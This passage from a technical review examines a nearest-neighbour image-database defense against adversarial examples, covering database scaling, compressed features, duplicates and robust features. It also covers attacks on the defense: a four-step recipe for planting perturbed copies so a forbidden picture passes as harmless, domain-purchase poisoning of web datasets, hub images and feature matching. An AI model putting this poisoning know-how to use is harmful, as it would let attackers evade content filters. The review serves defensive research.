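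accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂ N

Each doubling of the database therefore adds about the same number of points, b. The pattern held at every perturbation size they tested, in both the gray-box and black-box settings. They published the results only as a graph, so the exact value of b is not known.

The table shows roughly how much accuracy improves when the database doubles in size. The billion hashtag-selected photographs are 9.6 doublings larger than ImageNet, and the average gain per doubling is 2.2 points on clean pictures, 1.8 in the gray-box setting and 2.9 in the black-box setting. But these databases differ in content as well as size, and the gains are very uneven. Between ImageNet and YFCC-100M, a doubling adds 2.3 points on clean pictures and only 0.4 in the gray-box setting. Between YFCC-100M and the billion photographs, it adds 2.0 points on clean pictures and 4.6 in the gray-box setting.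 YFCC-100M is much weaker under attack than one would expect from its size or clean accuracy, and the 2019 paper doesn't explain why.

A similar puzzle had come up in training networks. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, found that performance grew with the logarithm of the number of training images, up to 300 million, but an earlier study that trained on YFCC-100M had seen a plateau. Sun and colleagues suspected that the plateau occurred because YFCC-100M is less varied, since all its pictures come from Flickr, or because the earlier networks were too small to benefit.

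Dubey and colleagues cite that logarithmic result as a precedent, along with a similar one by Mahajan and colleagues. The comparison is loose, since training images change the network, while stored photographs change only what the search can find. Still, Mahajan and colleagues saw the trend weaken in two situations that could also arise here. Gains shrank as accuracy approached its limit of 100%, and they also shrank between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images on tasks where accuracy was far below that limit.

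A larger database also improves accuracy on clean pictures, so higher accuracy under attack need not mean that the attack does less damage. The gray-box attack lowers accuracy by 18.5 points from its clean level with the ImageNet database and by 21.9 points with the billion photographs, so in this setting the larger database mostly makes the neighbour search a better classifier. The black-box attack does become less damaging, lowering accuracy by 9.4 points instead of 15.9. This fits the d + 2r bound, in which more photographs reduce d but not r, which is probably larger in the gray-box setting.

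A denser database even has a drawback, which Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, analysed. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a stored picture from rank k to a better rank j among the neighbours of a query. The attacker must typically close about

1 − (j/k)^(1/ℓ)

of the distance between the two, where ℓ measures how many dimensions the features vary in locally. For ResNet-50 features of ImageNet pictures, ℓ is often above 30. At ℓ = 30, going from rank 1,000 to rank 50 means closing about 9.5% of the distance. That fraction settles to a fixed value as the database grows, but the distance itself shrinks towards zero, so the attacker has less far to go. Furon found that the theory closely matched four collections of a billion vectors each.

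The shrinkage is slow, about 7% for every tenfold increase in database size if ℓ is 30, and it is harmless where the pictures that move up belong to the right class. The danger is greatest where classes overlap. Wang and colleagues proved that in those regions a classifier using a fixed number of neighbours loses all its robustness as the database grows without bound.

### Why 50 billion photographs did worse than one billion

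The largest database came second in every column. Its photographs had not been chosen to suit ImageNet, and its compressed features were made by a different pooling method. Dubey and colleagues did not test these two differences separately, but another of their results limits how much of the gap the choice of photographs can explain.

At equal size, hashtag-selected collections beat random ones by 1 to 4 points. The hashtag-selected billion scored 58.7% in the black-box setting, so if that margin holds at a billion photographs, a random billion with the ordinary features would have scored between 54.7% and 57.7%. The database of 50 billion photographs scored 49.1%, at least 5.6 points lower, although more than five doublings in size should have raised its accuracy. The choice of photographs accounts for at most 4 of the 9.6 points between the two databases, so the features probably account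 for most of the rest.

If so, the compressed features failed mainly under attack, because the two databases are only half a point apart on clean pictures. The pooling could be one reason. A change at a single position in one of the network's grids has little effect on an average but can set a new maximum in the R-MAC features used for the 50 billion images. Indexing the same billion photographs both ways would test this.

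The result is therefore weak evidence about whether 50 billion photographs are better than one billion. It does show that a defender can lose more by compressing the features than by storing fewer photographs. Storage costs made the compression necessary.

### Which photographs to keep

A random photograph helps only if it resembles something the classifier has to recognize. If one social media picture in 50 showed an ImageNet class, a random 50 billion would include a billion useful pictures. Most of the other 49 billion would never be among the 50 nearest neighbours of any image being classified, so they would take up storage without affecting the prediction.

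Research on training supports the idea that similarity to the test pictures matters more than the size of the collection. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained the image-and-caption model CLIP on about 200 million web pictures and on reduced versions of that collection. Accuracy stayed level or rose slightly when they removed the 100 million pictures least similar to the test images, but fell sharply when they removed the most similar ones first. A neighbour search should depend on similarity even more directly, but an attack can move a picture's features to places that ordinary pictures rarely reach, where photographs that are useless for clean pictures may turn up as neighbours.

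Hashtags are a crude way to find similar pictures, but Mahajan and colleagues found that training on images with the 1,500 hashtags that match ImageNet classes produced better ImageNet classifiers than training on twice as many unselected images. But on a version of ImageNet with 9,000 classes, networks trained on images with 17,000 hashtags were about 7 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the 1,500. A defender who adds classes to the classifier will therefore probably need new photographs as well.

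Balance between classes may matter too. In the collection with 17,000 hashtags, the most common, #fineart, appears over a million times as often as the rarest, #shirtfront. Mahajan and colleagues gained 5 to 6 points in training by drawing more evenly from common and rare hashtags. In a neighbour search, a class with only ten photographs can fill at most ten of the 50 places. Dubey and colleagues report no attempt to balance their databases.

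The opposite approach is to delete harmful photographs. Geirhos and colleagues, whose weighting rules the previous section described, removed 26,257 ImageNet training photographs, about 2% of the collection, that had each contributed to at least 128 wrong decisions. This raised the best accuracy from 83.6% to 83.7%, but giving such photographs less weight worked better. The researchers also added pictures of 64 classes from outside ImageNet, and accuracy on ImageNet changed by no more than 0.04 points, which suggests that a modest number of irrelevant pictures does almost no harm when the features are good.

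### Copies of the test images

If the database contains copies of the test images, the defense can find the clean original of an altered image, which it could not do with a new photograph. Dubey and colleagues do not report removing copies, and the 0.3% that Mahajan and colleagues found on Instagram is only one estimate of how common such copies are.

Other collections overlap with ImageNet's test images much more or somewhat less. Sun and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million web images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues in LAION-400M, a public one. Both teams also checked ImageNet's own training set:

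| Collection | Test images with a copy or near-copy | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.14% | Mayilvahanan and colleagues |
| Instagram, 3.5 billion | 0.30% | Mahajan and colleagues |
| ImageNet training set | 1.78% | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet training set | 2.67% | Mayilvahanan and colleagues |
| JFT-300M | 11.1% | Sun and colleagues |

The two figures for the training set, 1.6% and 1.78%, differ because each team used its own criterion to separate near-copies from similar pictures. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an earlier count of 797 test images, or 1.6%, that also appear in the training set. Mahajan and colleagues mistakenly quote the 1.78% as the overlap with JFT-300M, but that overlap is six times as large.

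These copies make almost no difference in training. When Sun and colleagues removed the near-duplicates from the test set, their best network's accuracy went from 79.2% to 79.3%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) likewise reports no drastic change after removing nearly 50,000 pictures from JFT-300M that matched test images from several benchmarks.

A neighbour search uses stored pictures more directly than a trained network does, so those findings may not carry over. But the effect of copies must be small. A single copy is only one of the 50 neighbours, and it contributes ResNet-50's prediction for the clean picture, which is wrong about a quarter of the time. Even if every test image with a copy were classified correctly only because of that copy, the accuracy with the billion photographs would be at most 0.3 points too high. That is half of the defense's narrow gray-box lead over the crop ensemble,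 but far less than the 17.6 points gained over the ImageNet database. ImageNet's training set contains a larger share of copies, so correcting for them might increase that gain.

The overlap with the 50 billion images is harder to judge. If the number of copies grew in proportion to the size of the database, about 2,100 test images, or 4.3%, would have a copy in it. The overlap with YFCC-100M is also uncertain, because its images come from Flickr, which Mahajan and colleagues name as one of the sources that make image collections overlap.

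Near-copies can also take up several of the 50 neighbour places. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* notes that 68% of the test images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, so many of the neighbours for one of these images could be other photographs of that building. The defense can legitimately succeed this way, but such a class is an easier test than one where every picture shows a different object.

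### A billion photographs with newer features

Geirhos and colleagues also searched a billion photographs, but they tested no attacks. They combined ImageNet's training set with part of JFT-3B, a larger successor to JFT-300M. They replaced the JFT labels with ones from ViT-22B, a very large classifier, and discarded pictures whose new labels matched no ImageNet class. Like the hashtag-selected collection, this database was chosen for the task and labelled by a machine. Copies are less of a worry here because *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced JFT-3B, reports removing 927,000 duplicates.

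The error rate kept falling all the way to a billion photographs. Geirhos and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for their largest DinoV2 network, which amounts to

error ≈ 117.6 × (log₁₀ N)^(−0.943)

with the error in per cent. They fitted a similar curve for the smallest one. The curves give these values:

| Photographs | Small network (21 million parameters) | Large network (300 million parameters) |
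|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 63% | 42% |
| 1 million | 29% | 22% |
| 1 billion | 19% | 15% |

For the large network, the first thousandfold increase in database size removes 20 points of error and the second only 7. Each doubling reduces the error by less than the one before it, unlike in the 2019 experiments, where the gain stayed about the same. The difference may arise because a system that is already right 78% of the time has less room to improve. If the curve continued to 50 billion images, the error would fall by only about 2 more points.

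Accuracy also rises with database size when the database is smaller. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) varied the number of ImageNet training pictures per class from one to all of them, and neighbour search became more accurate with every increase.

A larger database helps more when the test images are unusual. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, Geirhos and colleagues raised accuracy from 62.8% to 73.7% by switching from the ImageNet database to the larger JFT database. On ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs collected to resemble the original test images, the switch raised accuracy only from 75.6% to 77.6%.

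A larger network can also compensate for a smaller database. The small DinoV2 network needed all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs to reach an accuracy that the medium one reached with about 150,000 and the large one with about 70,000. According to the fitted curves, the large network with roughly 10 million photographs would match the accuracy of the small one with a billion.

In 2019, Dubey and colleagues classified 47.1% of clean pictures correctly with the ImageNet database. Geirhos and colleagues classified 83.6% correctly with the same photographs, but with better features and the correct labels. Much of the benefit of the billion photographs in 2019 may therefore have come from compensating for weak features.

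### Can robust features replace more photographs?

Better accuracy on clean pictures does not guarantee better accuracy under attack. *THAT* (Wu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial images made during training. The network has two output heads, one that classifies the picture and one that produces 128 features for a neighbour search.

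They trained the feature head with a contrastive loss, which rewards a network for placing matching pictures close together and others far apart. Let u be the features of the altered picture, v the features that a second, fixed network gives the unaltered original, and v₁, v₂ and so on the features of other pictures. The loss is

−log [ exp(u·v/τ) / (exp(u·v/τ) + Σ exp(u·vᵢ/τ)) ]

where τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. It is small when u lies closer to v than to any of the others. In terms of the d + 2r bound, this training attacks r directly, by teaching the network to keep an altered picture's features near those of the original.

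To classify a picture, Wu and colleagues found its 50 nearest neighbours in ImageNet's training set and averaged their correct labels, giving closer neighbours more weight. They compared the results with those from 2019, using ten-step PGD and the same measure of perturbation size:

| Features | Database | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 1 billion photographs | 46.2% |
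| Ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet training set | 28.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet training set | 35.3% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | ImageNet training set | 45.6% |

With about 1/800 of the photographs, the adversarially trained ResNet-152 comes within 0.6 points of the 2019 defense. But much of the improvement comes from ResNet-152 having three times as many layers as ResNet-50. With ResNet-50 in both cases, adversarial training closes 6.7 points (38%) of the 17.6-point gap between the two databases. Wu and colleagues report a larger gain of 11.8 points because, without explanation, they give the older ImageNet result as 23.5% instead of the 28.6% that Dubey and colleagues report.

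The attacks may also differ. In other experiments in the same series, Wu and colleagues used attacks targeting a randomly chosen class, which are usually easier to resist than the untargeted attacks used in 2019. They say they adopted the 2019 limit on perturbations, but not whether they also switched to untargeted attacks. If they did not, the 45.6% figure overstates the defense's robustness.

Another of their experiments compares neighbour search with ordinary classification more cleanly. They trained a ResNet-152 only on unaltered pictures, and it classified 78.9% of clean test images correctly. Under ten-step PGD, with changes of up to 16/255 per value, its softmax output was right 0.66% of the time, while a neighbour search using the same network's features was right 15.08% of the time. After 500 steps, a much longer attack than any in the 2019 paper, the search was still right 10.71%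 of the time. The network and the database of 1.28 million photographs stayed the same, so the improvement comes from the search alone. However, the attack was apparently aimed at the classifier, and an attack on the features could reduce the search's accuracy further.

Adversarial training raised the neighbour search's accuracy to 35.4% at ten attack steps and 27.7% at 500. But the adversarially trained ResNet-152 did better without the search, as its classification head scored 54.7% at ten steps and 44.2% at 1,000. Even the smaller ResNet-50 scored 49.6% at ten steps. Looking up neighbours among 1.28 million photographs therefore makes an adversarially trained network less accurate. Adversarial training with ten attack steps is about ten times as slow as ordinary training, but a defender who has done it seems to need no database.

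A much larger database might reverse that result, since more photographs helped ordinary features so much. Robust features may also have become better at judging similarity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning made CLIP and DINO networks better match human judgements of which pictures look alike, even for unaltered pictures. None of these experiments searched a billion photographs with robust features.

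## What can an attacker do with a copy of the database, or by adding images to it?

Dubey and colleagues also designed two attacks for an attacker who knows that the system searches for neighbours and has a collection of photographs to search. This "attack database" can be a full or partial copy of the defender's database, or a separate collection. Both attacks find the suspect picture's 50 nearest neighbours in the attack database, then take ten PGD-style steps.

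The nearest-neighbour prediction attack, PGD-PR, uses the step

x* = x + α · sign[ ∇ₓ L(h(x), y) + γ Σ ∇ₓ′ L(h(x′), y) ]

where x is the suspect picture, y its correct class, h the classifier and α the step size. The sum runs over the 50 neighbours x′, which the attacker finds once and then keeps. The first term is ordinary PGD. The second adds the loss on the neighbours, with a weight γ of 0.05.

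The nearest-neighbour feature-space attack, PGD-FS, ignores the classifier and the correct class. It is meant to push the picture's features g(x) away from those of its neighbours:

x* = x + α · sign[ Σ ∇ₓ′ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖² ]

### What the printed formulas would do

The symbol ∇ₓ′ stands for the gradient with respect to the neighbour's pixels. This is odd, because the attacker can change only the suspect image.

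In PGD-PR, each neighbour's gradient shows how to change that neighbour so that ResNet-50 misclassifies it. The attacker applies these changes to the image being attacked instead, which might work if similar images share weaknesses. Together, the 50 neighbours contribute 2.5 times as much as the image itself if their gradients all agree (50 × 0.05), but only about 0.35 times as much if the gradients point in unrelated directions (√50 × 0.05). Their contribution is the same at every step because the neighbours never change.

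If the subscript is a misprint and should be x, the second term disappears, because the loss on a stored photograph doesn't depend on the suspect picture, and PGD-PR becomes ordinary PGD. On either reading, PGD-PR is a poor test of the defense, because it isn't designed to change which photographs the search returns, which is the only way to change the defense's answer.

In PGD-FS, the direction of the attack depends on the gradient's subscript, which shows whether the gradient is taken with respect to the neighbour x′ or the suspect image x. For a linear feature extractor, g(x) = Ax, the gradient of the squared feature distance with respect to the neighbour is 2Aᵀ(Ax′ − Ax), and the gradient with respect to the suspect image is the negative of that. Adding the neighbour's gradient to the suspect image would pull it towards its neighbours, which helps the defender. A real network is not linear,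 but the effect would probably be much the same for images with similar features.

PGD-FS lowered accuracy in the experiments, so Dubey and colleagues probably computed the gradients with respect to the suspect image. This fits the description by Wiyatno and colleagues, who present the attack as a search for an altered image whose features differ as much as possible from those of the stored images.

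With that correction, the attack turns out to be simple. If c is the average of the 50 neighbours' features, then

Σ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² = 50 ‖g(x) − c‖² + a constant

so the attacker is pushing the picture away from a single point. Nothing tells the attack where to go instead. A golden retriever pushed away from 50 golden retrievers may end up among other golden retrievers. An attack that also pulled the picture towards photographs of a wrong class, as the ASK attack does, would probably do more damage, but Dubey and colleagues did not try one.

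### Three experiments with a copied database

Dubey and colleagues report these experiments only as curves, so the results below give directions rather than values.

In the first experiment, the attacker had the ResNet-50, the feature extractor and the same billion hashtag-selected photographs that the defender searched. Dubey and colleagues compared ordinary PGD, PGD-PR and PGD-FS at increasing perturbation sizes. The defense gave only limited robustness against the attacks designed to defeat it, and they concluded that it is not effective against an attacker with full knowledge.

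The other two experiments used PGD-FS against a database of 500 million photographs. In one, the attacker had a random subset of that database, and accuracy fell as the subset grew. In the other, the attacker and the defender each had 500 million photographs, and Dubey and colleagues varied how many the two collections shared. Accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew, but the defense remained effective when the overlap was small.

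These results are hard to explain, because a partial copy of the database, or even a separate collection chosen by the same hashtags, should work almost as well as the full database. A random 50 million of the 500 million photographs contains about five of the picture's true 50 nearest neighbours. The 50 nearest photographs in that sample are spread over roughly the 500 nearest in the full database. If the features vary in 20 dimensions, those 500 reach only about 12% further out than the nearest 50, so the average c should be in nearly the same place. The average from the separate collection should be close to it too.

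One possible explanation is that the neighbours surround the picture fairly evenly, so c is very close to g(x) and the direction of the push depends on exactly which 50 photographs the attacker has. Another is that the code followed the printed formula more closely than the results suggest. The paper doesn't include a comparison with an attack on the features that uses no database, so it doesn't show how much the copy helped the attacker.

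### Can the database be a secret?

Dubey and colleagues call their approach "security-by-obfuscation" and concede that it is insecure against an attacker who knows everything. They argue that it may still be practical because an outsider would struggle to obtain the same hundreds of millions of images. A defender could also choose the images at random.

This runs against Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to adversarial images in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defense, and regard resistance to such attackers as a bare minimum. The main experiments on the projection defense tested this kind of attacker.

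The principle does allow some secrets. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the keys. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likewise allows a defender to hide some things, provided the attacker at least knows the network's architecture and training algorithm and can submit queries. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues require that the defender be able to replace a secret easily after a leak and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system.

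A photograph collection does badly on the first condition because the supply of photographs is limited. At an assumed 1,000 photographs a second each, 100 GPUs could index 500 million new ones in under an hour and a half, but Mahajan and colleagues found at most 940 million with suitable hashtags. If a database of 500 million leaked and the defender drew another 500 million at random from the same supply, the new database would share about 53% of its photographs with the old one. According to Dubey and colleagues' results, that much overlap helps the attacker.

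The second condition may be easier to meet, because each answer combines 50 stored predictions and reveals little about any one photograph. Dubey and colleagues did not test this. A system that showed users the retrieved photographs to explain its answers would not meet the condition.

The data an attacker needs would also fit on a portable drive. PGD-FS uses the neighbours' features rather than the photographs, and the features of 500 million photographs take up 512 GB.

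How easily an outsider can copy the collection depends on who built it. A social media company can limit bulk downloads, but the photographs are public and the method for choosing the hashtags is published. Someone who downloaded a random tenth of the eligible photographs would hold about a tenth of the defender's database. Most other defenders would have to start from a public collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains that the maintainers of many large collections publish a list of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. LAION-5B, for example, lists 5 billion images with their captions. A defender could keep secret which of these images the system uses, but an attacker who indexed all of them would have every image in the defender's selection.

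### Planting pictures in the database

An attacker may be able to attack the defense without reading the database, because anyone can post a photograph on social media and the defense treats stored photographs as trustworthy. Deliberately corrupting stored or training data is called poisoning. No published study has tested poisoning on this defense, so the argument that the defense is vulnerable relies on reasoning and on experiments with related systems.

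Suppose someone wants a forbidden picture to pass as harmless. The attack could go like this:

1. Make several copies of the picture and alter each one until ResNet-50 confidently assigns it to a harmless class, while keeping its 256 search features close to those of the original.
2. Post the copies with a hashtag that will get them into the collection.
3. Wait until the defender has indexed them.
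4. Submit the original picture, unaltered.

The search should then return the planted copies, because they are closer to the original than any other photograph in the database. Making the database larger does not prevent this.

The weak point is the stored predictions. The defense labels every image in the database with the same undefended ResNet-50 it is meant to protect, and a small perturbation can make that model mislabel almost any picture. An attacker can therefore add an altered photograph that is stored with a class of the attacker's choosing. The planted copies also don't have to stay within a perturbation size of 0.06, since the attacker submits a different picture for classification.

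The attacker's main difficulty is changing the prediction without changing the features used in the search. Those features are only a small summary of the values from which ResNet-50 computes its prediction, so the attacker should have considerable freedom to change one without the other, but nobody has measured how much. A website that compresses uploaded photographs might also damage the alterations.

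Getting the copies into the database looks easy, at least for the hashtag-selected collections. If only about 940 million photographs are eligible, a collection of a billion has to include nearly all of them, so a new post with the right hashtag would probably be included. Getting copies into a randomly selected collection is less certain, because the attacker can't tell which posts the defender will choose. The attacker can check for success by submitting the original from time to time and seeing whether the answer has changed.

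Carlini and colleagues found that when a collection is distributed as a list of addresses, an attacker can also buy expired domain names on the list and choose what later users download from them. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In each of the ten collections they studied, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images.

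Such an attacker can replace an image but not its caption. This makes it harder to corrupt a model trained on both, but it would not protect this defense, which computes both the features and the prediction from the image alone. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

### How many planted neighbours change the answer

Suppose that 30 of a picture's 50 neighbours vote for the right class, 10 for the runner-up and 10 for other classes. Every planted picture that enters the nearest 50 pushes another picture out. In the worst case, each one adds a vote for the runner-up and removes one for the right class, so the lead of 20 shrinks by two. Ten planted pictures produce a tie at 20 votes each, and 11 put the runner-up ahead, 21 to 19.

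Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, turned this argument into a guarantee. If the leading class has s_a votes and the runner-up s_b, the answer stays the same as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

⌈(s_a − s_b + t) / 2⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and t is 1 if the leading class wins ties and 0 if it loses them. In the example, the guarantee covers 10 poisoned examples if the right class wins ties and 9 if it doesn't. It holds however the attacker designs the examples, and it also covers attackers who alter or delete stored ones.

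The worst case of 11 planted pictures is somewhat pessimistic, because the attacker needs 15 if they push out photographs of each class in proportion to its votes. Either number is tiny compared with a billion, and neither grows with the database. Even if all 50 neighbours agree, the guarantee covers at most 25 poisoned examples.

Jia and colleagues used 5,000 neighbours in their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Using more neighbours lowered accuracy when there was no attack, but made it fall more slowly as the number of poisoned examples grew. Better features, from CLIP, raised the guaranteed accuracy by 43% with 500 poisoned examples in CIFAR-10, presumably because the neighbours agreed more often and the winning label had a larger lead.

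The guarantee assumes equal votes, so it doesn't cover the version of the defense that did best in 2019, which uses diversity weights. With those weights, three planted pictures could be enough in the example above, if ResNet-50 classifies them with full confidence and the genuine neighbours with only 60% confidence.

Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, developed a method that can decide, for most test inputs, whether poisoning could change a nearest-neighbour prediction. *FCert* (2024) gives a guarantee against poisoning for classifiers that compare an input's features with those of a few labelled examples of each class, and proves that this guarantee is the largest possible for its method. Neither method was designed for a database whose labels come from a network that an attacker can fool.

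### Pictures that are everyone's neighbour

An attacker can surround one picture with a few planted copies, but would need many more to corrupt the answers for a whole class in the same way. If a class has a million photographs in the database and planted pictures have to fill 15 of every 50 places, the attacker needs to plant about 430,000. Far fewer could be enough if each were a near neighbour of many different pictures.

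Such items exist naturally in high-dimensional data, where researchers call them hubs. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, made them on purpose. They averaged the features of 100 sample queries, then altered an ordinary image with 1,000 steps of PGD to move its features towards that average. When they searched a collection of 5,000 images using 25,000 test captions, one altered image came first for more than 21,000 of the captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

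The attack was much weaker when the queries were images, as they are in this defense. On photographs of birds, the planted image came first for 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the network, and reached the top ten for 67% to 91%. But the collection contained only 200 images, so the top ten was a twentieth of it. In a database of a billion, an image has to be among the nearest one in 20 million to get a vote. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack works less well on image queries because the features of images lie close together. In one network, the average similarity between two random images was 0.292, compared with 0.014 between an image and a caption, so a planted image has to be closer to the query than genuine neighbours that are already close.

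Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* that the centre of a cluster of stored features is usually almost empty, so an item planted there can be closer to many queries than any genuine item is. When planted items made up about 1% of a database of text features, they took roughly 80% of the places in the top ten results. The attacker needed to know where the clusters were, but a copy of a tenth of the database was enough to achieve more than half of the full effect.

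This attack would be difficult to carry out on a web-scale image database. Planting one per cent of a billion images would take 10 million posts. Li and colleagues also insert feature lists directly, whereas an attacker who can only post images must find ones that produce those features. Li and colleagues' databases held hundreds of thousands of items, and tests with planted images have been smaller. *Vis-Poison* (2026), which plants misleading images in collections that AI models consult to answer questions, used at most 30,000 images.

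### Keeping planted pictures out

A defender can look for hubs before anyone exploits them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports finding 90% of planted hubs while flagging only 0.2% of the stored items. In a database of a billion photographs, deleting the flagged items would remove 2 million, which would do this defense little harm.

Hubs that target fewer queries are harder to stop. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that lowers the scores of items that come up for many typical queries. It cut the share of captions for which a general hub ranked first from 85% to zero, but hubs aimed at a narrow group of related captions still ranked first for 95% of them. Copies planted around a single picture would be even harder to detect, because they are neighbours of hardly anything else. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues more broadly that screening items on entry cannot contain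 coordinated poisoning of such databases.

Removing near-duplicates would be a simple defense against planted copies, since several altered versions of one picture would then count as only one vote. The attacker could respond with pictures that look different but have similar features. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) includes a similar attack, which alters an unrelated image until its features approach those of a chosen query image.

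Carlini and colleagues recommend that lists of web addresses include a digital fingerprint of every image, so users can tell whether it has changed since the maintainers first saw it. Six of the ten collections they studied now do so. Fingerprints don't help if the image was already malicious when it entered the list. A defender could avoid that problem by using only photographs posted before anyone knew about the system, but could then never replace a leaked database with newer photographs.

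## Does keeping the database secret help if the attacker knows the feature extractor?

Probably not much. Dubey and colleagues found that the defense stayed effective when the attacker's photographs overlapped little with the defender's, but they tested this only with PGD-FS, which pushes a picture away from neighbours the attacker already knows. An attacker could choose a destination instead. Let x be a picture of a golden retriever and t any photograph of a teapot. The attacker looks for

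x* = arg min ‖g(x′) − g(t)‖², over all x′ with Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

where g is the feature extractor. The database does not appear in this formula. If the two pictures end up with the same features, the search returns the same 50 photographs for both, whichever collection it searches. Most of those photographs should show teapots, because otherwise the defense would probably misclassify the clean teapot too.

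The attacker doesn't have to match the teapot's features exactly. If the altered picture's features are still a distance s from the teapot's, and the teapot's 50th nearest stored photograph is at distance d, then the altered picture's 50 nearest neighbours all lie within d + 2s of the teapot, by the same geometry as in the d + 2r bound. Adding photographs to the database makes d smaller, which tightens this bound in the attacker's favour.

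The attacker can also build a small copy of the defense from a public collection such as ImageNet's training set, try several target photographs on it, and submit the altered picture that works best. The copy doesn't need the defender's exact photographs, only ones of the same kind.

The argument so far is only reasoning, since no published experiment seems to have tried the attack on the web-scale defense. The attack fails if a perturbation size of 0.06 is too small to lower s enough. Several experiments on related systems give some evidence about whether it is too small.

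### Copying another photograph's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues ran almost exactly this attack on ordinary ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), four years before the defense appeared. They paired each source picture with a "guide" photograph of another class and let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a 0–255 scale. For a picture with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, this allows a perturbation size of up to about 0.08.

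On 100 random pairs, the network CaffeNet never assigned the altered picture to the source's class and assigned it to the guide's class in 95% of cases. Depending on the network, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% to 91% of pairs and shared at least two in 95% or more. In GoogLeNet, where the attack targeted averaged features much like those the defense searches, all three matched in 87% of pairs.

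Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the copied features looked unusual. They fitted a flat surface to the features of the guide's neighbours and found that the altered pictures' features lay about where a natural photograph's might. This is a problem for the manifold explanation because, even if the altered picture has left the manifold in pixel space, its features have not, so a search that compares features has nothing to correct.

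The experiment doesn't quite test the defense, because it used networks older than ResNet-50, a limit somewhat looser than 0.06, and three neighbours instead of 50. With half the pixel limit, the attack still closed more than a fifth of the distance to the guide in all but 0.1% of pairs, though closing a fifth of the distance is a weak test of success.

### An attack on retrieval without the stored pictures

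Zhao and Cho tested their retrieval-augmented network against an attacker who had the feature extractor used for the search and the ordinary classifier trained together with it, but not the stored images. In this "retrieval attack", the attacker fools the classifier in the hope that the altered features will also confuse the search. This is cruder than feature matching because it doesn't target the features directly.

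On ImageNet it was enough. The network's top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five ranked highest, fell from 77.68% to 20.17% under the single-step FGSM attack. (The paper's text prints the second figure as 0.20, evidently a proportion.) The two smaller datasets held up much better. These are the results for ten neighbours with local mixup, at the smallest FGSM perturbation reported for each dataset:

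| Dataset | Clean | Under attack | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top-5) | 77.7% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 53.0% | 14.1% |
| SVHN | 92.5% | 68.7% | 42.1% |

Zhao and Cho's ImageNet perturbation was small, roughly a third of the size allowed in the main 2019 experiments on the web-scale defense. They measure a mean squared change of 0.0001, which means about 0.01 per pixel value, or a perturbation size of roughly 0.02.

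The results probably differ between datasets partly because only the ImageNet version used the same features to find the neighbours and to weight them, so an attack on those features disturbed both steps. ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes, so a picture may not have to move far to reach the wrong one. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

Other attacks gave mixed results on ImageNet. A repeated version of FGSM with a mean squared change of 0.00001 had little effect, leaving accuracy at 77.3%, but four times that change reduced it to 17.7%. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the ordinary classifier's answer, reduced accuracy to 35.7% at every limit on the size of the change. It probably stopped as soon as it had fooled that classifier, without changing the features any further.

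Zhao and Cho are more hopeful. They show examples in which the search still returns roughly the right kind of picture under attack, and they credit the network's robustness largely to the search. But some of those examples come from the repeated attack at the strength that reduced accuracy to 17.7%, so they may not be typical.

### Sitawarin and Wagner's attack

In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner ran the most direct independent test of the defense, using MNIST handwritten digits. Their attacker has the whole database, so the test shows how strong the defense is without secrecy. It also shows how much the measured strength depends on the quality of the attack.

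A stored picture gets a full vote if it is among the K nearest and no vote otherwise. Pulling a wrong-class picture closer than the K-th neighbour therefore gains the attacker nothing, and their attack avoids wasting effort on it:

1. Pick a set of "guide" images from the database. Half are the nearest examples of one wrong class and half are the nearest examples of the right class.
2. Measure the distance η from the current picture to its K-th nearest neighbour, and use it as a threshold.
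3. Change the picture by gradient descent so that the wrong-class guides come inside the threshold and the right-class guides go outside it, while keeping the change short.
4. Every 10 to 100 steps, choose new guides and measure η again, because both go out of date as the picture moves.

In symbols, the attack minimizes

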